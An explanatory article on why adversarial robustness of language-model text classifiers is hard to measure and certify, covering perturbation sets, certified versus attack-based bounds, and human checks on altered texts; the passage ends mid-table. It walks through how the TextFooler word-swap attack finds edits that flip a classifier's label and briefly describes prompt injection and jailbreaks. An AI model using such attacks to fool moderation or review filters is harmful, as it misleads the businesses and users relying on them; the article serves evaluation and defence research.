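# Why the robustness of language models to adversarial text is hard to measure and certify outside benchmarks

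## What does it mean for a language model to be robust to adversarial text?

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue, answer or label the text it receives. Its output depends on the exact wording of the input, including details a human reader would overlook. Adversarial text is text that someone has worded to make a model err, and in the loosest sense a model is robust if such wording does not make it err. To measure robustness, a researcher has to decide which rewordings count and what to conclude when nobody has found one that makes the model err.

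An online shop that sells films, books and household goods might use a language model to label each customer review or message as positive or negative. The shop would publish positive reviews at once and have an employee read negative ones before publication. In this job the model is a classifier, which means it assigns each text one label from a fixed list.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a small neural network, trained on film reviews, that correctly classified a review as negative when it included the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" and the name of a notorious flop. Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the classification to positive. A shop that used such a model to choose positive reviews for its product pages could publish the complaint by mistake. Other reviews needed more edits before the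 classification changed. In one, the researchers' search program changed 15 words, and "looked very cheesy" became "seemed supremely dorky", which some readers may no longer accept as a paraphrase.

That network was tiny by present standards, but *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) cites recent work in which adversarial edits also affect large language models used as classifiers.

### Robust accuracy

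The perturbation set of an input is the collection of altered versions that a test or proof considers. Jia and colleagues built theirs from word lists. Each word in a review has a short list of permitted replacements, which includes the word itself, and the perturbation set holds every text made by picking one entry from each list. Ten replaceable words with five options each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, versions. For the film reviews in IMDB, a standard test collection, they counted a median of 10<sup>31</sup> versions per review and a maximum of 10<sup>271</sup>.

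Write F for the classifier, x for a text, y for its correct label and P(x) for its perturbation set. The classifier is robust at x when

$$F(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in P(x).$$

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, state the condition in this form. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in P(x_i)\big],$$

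where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This is a harsh standard. One wrong label among 10<sup>31</sup> versions makes the whole review count as a failure. And because the unaltered text belongs to its own perturbation set, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

In this literature, an attack is a program that searches the perturbation set for a version of the input that the model mislabels. Its success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which it makes the model fail. Researchers usually attempt only inputs that the model already labels correctly, so the success rate and the accuracy after the attack need not add up to 100%. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ran their attack TextFooler on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. By changing about 6% of the words, the attack reduced accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9%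 to 13.6%, a success rate of about 85% on the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

A valid adversarial example is an altered text that the model mislabels but human readers still give the original label. Jin and colleagues also ask that it keep the meaning of the source and read naturally. Without some such condition, the test would not measure robustness, because an attacker could rewrite a complaint as praise and the model's new label would count as an error even though it was correct.

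A robustness figure also depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For the shop, the attacker might be a rival seller who wants a damaging review to pass as positive. The rival can write anything and use a few customer accounts, but sees only whether the review appears immediately. TextFooler assumes a different attacker, who swaps words for near-synonyms, reads the model's confidence scores, and can query the model many times. Its attacks on BERT took an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review. A model's score against one of these attackers may be a poor guide to its robustness against the other.

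### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack produces altered text that anyone can check, but a failed one shows only that a particular program, with a particular amount of effort, did not find text that fools the model. Yang and colleagues ran three attack programs against BERT on the same 1,000 IMDB reviews, with the same lists of replacement words. TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% of the reviews, a second program on 87.1%, and their own on 89.9%. Someone who had stopped after TextFooler would have counted 286 reviews as safe, but the strongest program succeeded on at least 185 of those. The experiment does not establish whether the 101 reviews that survived the strongest program are safe. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how the researcher applied them.

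Accuracy under the best attack found is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input, but a better search might also find successful attacks on some of the remaining inputs.

The lower bound comes from certificates. A certificate is a proof that a model's output on one input stays the same, or stays acceptable, across a stated perturbation set, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and carry a certificate. The usual proof methods, which a later section explains, gain speed by allowing for more than the network can actually do. They can fail on an input that is in fact robust, so a failed proof settles as little as a failed attack. Together the two give

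$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best attack found}.$$

Jia and colleagues computed both ends for the same type of small network after three kinds of training, on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training method | Certified accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation (adding randomly altered reviews to the training data) | 0.3% | 35.2% |
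| Training aimed at the certificate itself | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row the two bounds nearly meet, and the remaining gap is smaller than the sampling error of a test on 1,000 reviews. This result came with a drop in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The middle row is much harder to interpret because the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, so it may or may not be a large improvement on 7.9%. Either a stronger attack would lower the upper bound or a tighter proof would raise the lower one, but we can't determine which from these data.

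Certificates also have limits. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs apply to specific examples, so a certificate for one review in the shop's test file does not cover the review that arrives tomorrow. Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume the defender has the attacker's list of synonyms, which is seldom the case.

### Finding, proving and counting failures

Yang and colleagues distinguish three problems: finding one failure, as attacks try to do; ruling out all failures, as certificates do; and estimating how common failures are. Their results for BERT on IMDB show that the answers can differ widely.

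When few enough edits are allowed, a computer can check every possible combination. With at most three word replacements allowed per review, exhaustive checking found a failure in 38.48% of a random sample of reviews and certified the other 61.52%, leaving no gap between the upper and lower bounds on robustness. Certified reviews took an average of 6,448 seconds each (about 1.8 hours), and Yang and colleagues, who ran the checks, omitted results for four replacements because checking took too long.

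To estimate how common failures are, they drew 5,000 random altered versions of each review, with up to a quarter of the words replaced. By a standard statistical inequality (Hoeffding's), a sample of N versions puts the estimated share of correct labels within ε of the true share, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

$$N > \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Their 5,000 draws are enough to keep the error within 2.5 percentage points with 99.5% confidence. BERT gave the right label to more than nine in ten of the random versions for 90.66% of the reviews. Their attack succeeded 89.9% of the time against the same model on the same kind of review.

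Both results hold because failures exist near almost every review but make up only a small part of each perturbation set. A customer who happens to choose a different synonym will seldom cause a failure, but someone who searches for a failure will probably find one.

Sampling cannot replace a proof, however. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. For a review with 10<sup>31</sup> versions, that failure rate still leaves 10<sup>22</sup> texts for an attacker to find.

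### Other things called robustness

Everything so far concerns worst-case edits, where a model fails if it mishandles even one version of a text. Researchers also use "robustness" to describe how well a model handles natural variation, which is variation that arises without an attacker, such as differences in typos, dialect, style and topic. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes natural variation as a shift in the kind of data a model receives and an adversarial perturbation as a change to a particular input.

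Natural variation in text can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems from 90% to 70%, even though the model was reasoning step by step. A small drop in average accuracy can also hide much larger drops on some questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On one multiple-choice test, the overall accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 fell by only 2.1 percentage points. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for chance, while on some other questions it rose. Zhang and colleagues saw the same instability with random web pages, which are closer to natural text. The shop's overall accuracy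 could therefore hold steady while the model mislabels messages it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

Resistance to hostile instructions is a separate kind of robustness. For example, a customer message might contain an instruction to the model to mark the message as positive. In prompt injection, the model obeys an instruction contained in the material it was given to process. A jailbreak is a related attack in which a prompt gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) distinguishes paraphrases and spelling errors, which change the wording but not the intended task, from injected instructions, which are meant to replace it.

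A good result in one of these senses carries over to another only for the texts that both cover. A certificate against synonym swaps protects the shop when a customer innocently picks one of the listed synonyms, but it gives no assurance about a misspelling outside the lists or a message that tells the model what to answer.

### Why sentiment became the usual test

Studies in this area repeatedly use three collections of English reviews. IMDB has 25,000 "highly polar" film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, according to Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It is the two-label version of a collection that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues published in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), and the benchmark *GLUE* (2018) uses it. *Character-level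 Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) introduced Yelp Polarity, which has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. One or two stars count as negative and, in Jin and colleagues' description, four or five count as positive.

Tasks with two labels are appealing partly because a program can immediately check whether an attack has worked, so nobody has to judge a free-text answer. The data are also cheap. Yelp's customers had already supplied the star ratings, and Socher and colleagues bought their labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where three people rated each phrase.

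The remaining reason is the assumption that swapping a word for a near-synonym leaves the sentiment of a review unchanged, so that a tester could generate millions of altered reviews and reuse the original label for each. Jia and colleagues say only that the replacement "ought not to change the label". They also found that the assumption fails quickly when swaps are chained. When they followed their lists from neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Partly for this reason, they allowed only one replacement per word, always relative to the original text.

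Researchers still use the same collections. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, reports certified accuracy on SST-2, and *LBA* (2026) tests a new attack on IMDB and Yelp. In *LBA*, GPT-4o correctly labelled 93.3% of the original IMDB reviews and 98.4% of the Yelp reviews. The shop's incoming messages would probably be harder to label, since they include lukewarm and mixed opinions, which a collection of highly polar reviews leaves out.

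## What does a robustness score on a sentiment dataset measure?

A sentiment classifier's accuracy under attack depends on the model, the attack program, what the program may change and how long it may search. Many of these programs follow the same plan as TextFooler.

### One review under attack

Suppose the shop's classifier receives the complaint "A dull film with clumsy dialogue" and labels it negative with confidence 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The scores in this example are fictional.)

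TextFooler starts by finding out which words matter most to the label. It deletes each word in turn, submits the rest, and records how far the confidence falls. If p<sub>y</sub>(x) is the model's confidence in the correct label y, and x∖w is the text without the word w, the importance of w is

$$I(w) = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus w),$$

with an extra term if the deletion alone changes the label. Without "dull" the confidence is 0.61, so that word has an importance of 0.33. Without "clumsy" it is 0.72, and without "film" or "dialogue" it hardly moves. The program ignores function words such as "with", since replacing them tends to break the grammar, and begins with "dull".

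TextFooler then finds replacements for "dull" using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose similarity to "dull" is above 0.7. A grammar filter removes candidates that are a different part of speech, such as "dullness". A separate neural network then scores how close each new sentence is in meaning to the original, and TextFooler discards candidates that score below a threshold.

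Suppose three candidates remain. "Boring" gives a confidence of 0.95 in the negative label, "drab" 0.81 and "muted" 0.66. None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "muted", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "clumsy". There "awkward" lowers the confidence to 0.55, "gauche" to 0.47 and "ungainly" to 0.43. The last two both flip the label to positive, so TextFooler picks the one closest to the original meaning, say "gauche", and stops. The shop would publish "A muted film with gauche dialogue" as a positive review.

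This search took 13 queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and six for the candidates. With a limit of ten queries, the program would have stopped after "dull", and the researcher would have counted the review as a survivor. A rule allowing changes to at most a fifth of the words would also have blocked the attack, which replaced two of the six. A stricter meaning filter might have blocked it too, since "muted" is a doubtful synonym for "dull", but none of these limits would make the classifier less fragile.

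### The settings that move the score

Jin and colleagues tested how much two of these steps contribute. On MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the program changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of ranking them, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-level meaning filter had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. Tightening that filter raises accuracy, which matters for whether the altered texts are fair tests.

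The query limit can affect the score more than anything else. In *LBA*, TextFooler fooled BERT on 13.7% of MR sentences with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. Longer texts need more queries. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 queries per review on IMDB, and TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of the reviews. The average IMDB review has 215 words, and TextFooler's ranking step takes one query per word, so on a typical review it would reach the limit before trying any swaps.

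An attack with few queries or little information can compensate by changing more words. *LBA* compares TextFooler with five attacks that see only the model's label, not its confidence. With 50 queries per MR sentence, these attacks succeeded 90.7% of the time, far more often than TextFooler, but they changed between 14% and 31% of the words on average, compared with TextFooler's 11%. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. A small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 44.3% under one attack, 27.6% under a second and 5.8% under a third, which changed the most words and used the most queries.

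Implementations of the same attack can use different settings. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the TextBugger attack from two public software libraries. On IMDB, it succeeded 57% of the time with the first library and 79% with the second, but on SST-2 the first library's version did slightly better.

The score also depends on the model, as it is meant to. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of two older types of network to 0.0% and 0.3%, and that of BERT to 13.6%. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which used attacks other than synonym swaps, found that larger fine-tuned classifiers were not reliably more robust, and that attack success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack.

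The precision of a robustness score also depends on how many texts are attacked. When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 attempted reviews and about ten with 100. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and call its resilience remarkable. But they attacked only seven texts, and an attack that works 35% of the time would fail on all seven about once in twenty tries. A more serious problem is that the study's BERT model had not learned the task, so attacking it reveals little about robustness. Before any attack, it labelled only 48% of SST-2 sentences correctly, no better than guessing, whereas the BERT model that Asthana and colleagues trained reached 91.8%.

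### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

The results for TextFooler on IMDB show how far apart published figures can be when the attack and the dataset have the same names.

| Experiment | Model attacked | Query limit per review | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BERT | None (average use 1,134) | 85% |
| *LBA* | BERT | 1,000 | 75% |
| Asthana and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet together | 500 | 51% |
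| *LBA* | BERT | 400 | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT | 100 | 7% |

The BERT models in the first and last rows had the same accuracy on unaltered reviews. The attack on the last one ran out of queries, so its low success rate is not evidence of an excellent defence. The studies also differ in their software and their samples of reviews, so query limits probably don't explain the whole table. To compare two models, a researcher has to run the same version of the attack on both, with the same limits and the same reviews.

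### Live attacks and fixed test sets

All the scores in the table come from live attacks, which search for failures of the particular model under test. A fixed test set instead reuses altered texts saved from attacks on one or more earlier models. Testers don't have to run a new search for each model, and every model faces the same texts. Asthana and colleagues saved 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, mainly to train systems that recognise attacks. AdvGLUE, a much smaller set that human readers checked, is meant for scoring models.

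A fixed set of altered texts tends to overstate the robustness of any model that its makers did not attack. Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered IMDB reviews that had fooled either a convolutional network or a recurrent network. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the first group and 87.9% of the second, far more than it got right under a live attack. The attacked model scores zero on such a set by construction, so almost any newer model will look more robust.

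A fixed set of altered texts can overstate a model's robustness, and by how much depends on how the texts were made. Liu and colleagues altered Yelp reviews using older models only, then tried up to ten versions of each review on three large language models. Reviews altered with a method based on TextFooler fooled Meta's Llama-3-8B 9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 16% of the time. Reviews altered with the researchers' own method fooled the same two models 65% and 64% of the time.

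Live attacks can also give misleading results. A program like TextFooler uses small changes in the model's confidence to guide its search. If a model reports 0.9999 confidence for nearly every version of a review, deleting a word reveals almost nothing about that word's importance, and the search may fail even though some word swap would change the model's prediction. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) discusses this "illusion of robustness".

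Their paper, from the 2025 computational linguistics conference COLING, benchmarks defences on six datasets. They ran every attack with the default settings of one software library and used whole test sets instead of small samples, which makes the scores within the benchmark unusually comparable. The table shows some of their SST-2 results.

| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
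| Standard, no attack | 91.5% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Standard, under TextFooler | 6.6% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| PGD, under TextFooler | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Adversarial label smoothing, under TextFooler | 15.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| TTSO++, under TextFooler | 43.3% | 48.9% | 56.1% |

PGD alters the word vectors during training so that the model learns to handle such changes. It made training on SST-2 about six times slower for very little gain. Label smoothing trains the model to make less confident predictions. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, adjusts how the model's raw scores turn into confidence scores during training, and it adds almost no overhead.

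The gain from TTSO++ is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is real robustness. Wang and Lin credit the method with countering the illusion of robustness. But both attacks in the benchmark use confidence scores to guide their search, and TTSO++ changes those scores, so the defence may partly be disrupting the search. An adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, could rescale the scores first or use only the labels, but the default attack settings do neither.

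### Old models and old test sets

BERT dates from 2018, and the scores against it are now out of date. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined how many of the field's usual tools were also out of date. They reviewed 177 papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020 to 2022 and recorded which datasets the researchers had trained and tested on. Filtering left 101 pairs of training and test sets. They then used the training sets to train 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

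In 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on data from a different source. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers are unlikely to learn much about robustness from further work on these pairings. Sentiment classifiers also did well on fixed test sets that people had written to be difficult. On IMDB reviews edited so that the correct label changed, the best model scored 95.7%. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another still failed many of the equivalent tests for their task.

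DeBERTa, one of the models in the 2023 study, kept only 8.6% accuracy on SST-2 in the COLING benchmark. This is compatible with the 2023 result because a classifier can handle every difficult review written in advance and still fail when a program searches for its particular weaknesses.

Gupta and colleagues also doubt the attack scores. They counted an attack as successful only if OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that the altered text kept its true label and a detector trained to spot altered texts failed to flag it. On a test of sentence inference, TextFooler's success against the 2019 model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The lower figure probably understates the model's vulnerability, because the researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's output and the attack was not designed to evade it. They used 100 examples per dataset and no sentiment data, so the drop may be a different size for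 film reviews.

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the single score with a profile of the model. Their software tests eight kinds of change, including typos, lookalike characters, synonyms, altered sentence structure and irrelevant additions. For each kind, it reports the model's worst-case and average accuracy on the altered versions, with separate results for light and heavy edits. The profile could show the shop, for example, that its classifier handles a few typos but not many.

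The profile still involves choices that change the result. Chen and colleagues combine the levels of editing into one score per kind of change, giving the lightest edits half the weight, the next lightest a quarter, and so on. They favor light edits because they consider them more likely to preserve the meaning. They say the weights should depend on the risk of the task. If two teams chose different weights, their scores again could not be compared, though the separate results would let a reader see why.

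### How large language models fare

Most of the models above learned their task from thousands of labelled reviews. A shop today is more likely to use a large language model as a zero-shot classifier, describing the task in a prompt without providing labelled examples. Wang and Lin left such models out because, in preliminary tests, Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 were less accurate than the smaller classifiers even without an attack. Other researchers have attacked zero-shot classifiers, with very different results.

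| Model | Dataset | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | Confidence elicitation | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | Confidence elicitation | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini variant | Yelp | LBA, 200 queries | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini variant | MR | LBA, 50 queries | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B | MR | LBA, 50 queries | 90% |

The first two rows come from *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), in which the attack gets confidence scores by asking the model how sure it is. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.1%, a serious loss but far smaller than BERT's under TextFooler. The models did much worse under *LBA*. The attacks differ in their search methods and in how much they change, so the gap between the two Llama models should not be read as progress from one generation to the next. Against the GPT-4o variant, *LBA* replaced about a fifth of the words, and the original label may no longer be correct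 for some of those sentences.

Unguided edits seem to be becoming less effective. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B using spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Unguided edits fooled the models in about 1% of attempts or fewer, while attacks that adapted to each text succeeded at least a quarter of the time on every task.

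None of these word-swap tests includes a model newer than the GPT-4o variant from March 2025, but there are broader scores for later models. The adversarial robustness leaderboard in *aiXamine* (2026) gives Gemini 3 a score of 77.2 out of 100, GPT-5 71.6, GPT-4o 62.6 and Claude-4.5 61.6, slightly below the older Claude-3.5. Each score is an average of ten component scores, which for Gemini 3 range from 53 to 90, so the shop could not tell from the average how the model would handle a reworded complaint. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), a prompt injection at the end of the text reduced GPT-5's accuracy as a zero-shot sentiment classifier from 93% to 47.5%.

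## Do the altered texts still mean the same to a human reader?

When TextFooler changed "A dull film with clumsy dialogue" to "A muted film with gauche dialogue", the classifier's new label counted as an error. It is an error only if the new sentence is still a complaint. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real case where the meaning changed. TextFooler altered a film review's praise from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched its label from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success, though most readers would probably also call the altered review negative.

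### What stands in for a reader

An attack may try hundreds of candidate texts for one review, far too many for a person to check, so programs like TextFooler rely on minimum similarity scores instead. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the vectors u and v for the old and new word, or for the old and new sentence:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

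Research on adversarial examples began with images, where similarity is a reasonable check because a photograph of a panda with a little added noise still shows a panda. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that in text, adding "not" or replacing "good" with "tolerable" can reverse a sentence's sentiment even though the sentence looks almost the same. They call deciding whether the label still applies "inherently a human decision". Automatic fluency checks can also fail badly. In the paper's preliminary tests, a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English gave high scores to word salad.

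Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate texts altered by three attacks and concluded that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the real sentiment. This conclusion is weaker for TextFooler, one of the three, because readers agreed with the original label more often at its stronger setting than at its weaker one.

### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues asked readers whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28. The researchers then tightened TextFooler's filters until readers agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. This meant raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and adding a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%.

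| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Success rate, original filters | Success rate, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Morris and colleagues infer that models are "relatively robust" to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because a strict threshold also rejects swaps that readers would have accepted. The word threshold, which compares two words without regard to the sentence around them, causes most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing only that threshold raised the rate on IMDB to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing only the sentence threshold and 15.0% for removing only the grammar checker.

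Differences in filters also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an older program, GeneticAttack, because its filters were looser. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both, GeneticAttack's search did at least as well, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people as the last filter for AdvGLUE, the fixed test set mentioned earlier. They applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including SST-2. Five annotators labelled each machine-altered text that had passed the automatic filters. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four annotators chose the original label. On SST-2, the average attack success rate fell from 63.5% before filtering to 6.5% after it, and TextFooler's fell from 95.4% to 9.0%.

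According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the altered texts either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. The detailed figures for SST-2 differ from this.

| What happened to the altered SST-2 texts | Five word-level attacks, average | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: did not also fool two other models | 61.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Removed: more than 15% of words changed | 16.0% | 11.1% | 22.4% |
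| Removed: fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Removed: annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

Automatic filters removed about 78 of every 100 texts, and annotators then removed another 12. The first filter removed texts that fooled BERT but not two other models, a test unrelated to meaning. Such texts can still be valid adversarial examples against BERT, so the 6.5% figure understates how often the attacks found real errors.

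On average, the annotators rejected just over half of the texts they saw. They rejected 63% of those from TextFooler and 22% of those from TextBugger, which in this test introduced misspellings. These shares may overstate the problem. An edit that really reverses the sentiment of a sentence will make every competent model change its label, so the first filter probably let through a disproportionate number of invalid texts.

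### How readers label the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word-swapping attacks. The texts came from IMDB, Yelp and MR and had at most 50 words. Participants saw altered and unaltered texts mixed together, without being told which were which. They gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement on altered texts, because readers also disagreed with about 11% of the labels on unaltered texts.

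The average combines very different results for different attacks. Readers gave the original label to only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, two attacks in which a language model proposes the replacement words. Such a model proposes words that fit the gap, and Wang and colleagues note that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from that for unaltered texts.

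This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of TextFooler's successes are invalid. The readers in the 2020 study were unsure whether its edits preserved the meaning, but a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its sentiment. One edit changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is strange but doesn't sound negative. An adversarial example for a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the sentiment, so the strict filters probably discarded many valid examples along with the invalid ones.

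The altered texts seemed less natural to participants, who suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of them, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered texts. TextFooler did no better than average, at 61.5%. Changing more words made readers more suspicious, but it had no detectable effect on whether they gave the original label.

### People against programs

People might choose better synonyms than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. A web page highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction and showed the effect of each replacement. The researchers also ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews, and other people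 then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

The last column of the table below estimates how often each attack produced a valid adversarial example. It is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept their sentiment.

| Who or what chose the words | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid successes, as a share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
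| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The estimates are probably a little high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. Even so, RoBERTa looks almost as vulnerable to TextFooler after the human check as before it.

People did worse than TextFooler on both counts, and their failed attempts help explain why. Raters found the original sentiment intact in 90% of the edited texts that did not fool the model, but in only 58% of those that did. So in many of the supposed errors, the people had changed the sentiment and the model had classified the new text correctly. The three programs with at least some failed attempts to compare show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

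When people succeeded in fooling the model while preserving the sentiment, they took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. But the count for people omits the queries the web page used to find the important words. At one query per word, these would add about 200 for an average-length IMDB review, so the advantage over TextFooler is much smaller than it seems.

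The raters read whole reviews, whereas those in the 2023 survey read at most 50 words, which may be why BAE did so much better here (82% against 55.4%). A long review usually expresses its sentiment more than once. In one example, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the raters still gave the review the most negative score possible. A filter that rejected this swap because the two words differ in meaning would have discarded a review whose overall sentiment had not changed.

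Ratings published in 2026 fit this explanation. In *LBA*, ten volunteers labelled texts altered by five attacks that see only the model's label. They agreed with the original label for 62.8% to 70.4% of the MR sentences, depending on the attack. On IMDB reviews, agreement was between 86.9% and 90.6% for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth, HLA, which also changed the most words. The paper's new attack had the highest agreement on both datasets. The study used only 50 texts per attack on each dataset. The volunteers did not label any unaltered texts for comparison, so some of the disagreement may come from texts that were already ambiguous before they were altered.

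### Errors in both directions

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every text in the perturbation set should keep its original label. If the filter is too loose, the set includes texts whose sentiment has changed, and the model's correct labels for them are counted as errors. If the filter is too strict, it excludes valid adversarial examples, and the model looks more robust than it is.

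Having people check the successful attacks afterwards corrects the first error but may introduce the second. A program like TextFooler stops when it finds a text that changes the model's label. If readers then reject that text, the attack on that review counts as a failure, even though the program might have found a valid adversarial example if it had kept searching. The last column of the table above therefore probably understates how often an attacker who kept searching could succeed.

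### Do attackers need to be subtle?

All of these studies treat an altered text as better if it reads naturally. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that real attackers have other priorities. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood, and has no reason to hide that the text is odd. They therefore treat small edits and good grammar as less important than fooling the model, preserving the harmful message and using few queries, though they accept that spam and fake news work better when they read well.

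To imitate such attackers, they wrote ROCKET, a simple program that adds typing errors and distracting words. They compared it with existing attacks on BERT classifiers for several security tasks, giving every attack access only to the model's label. These are some of the attacks' success rates.

| Task | Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
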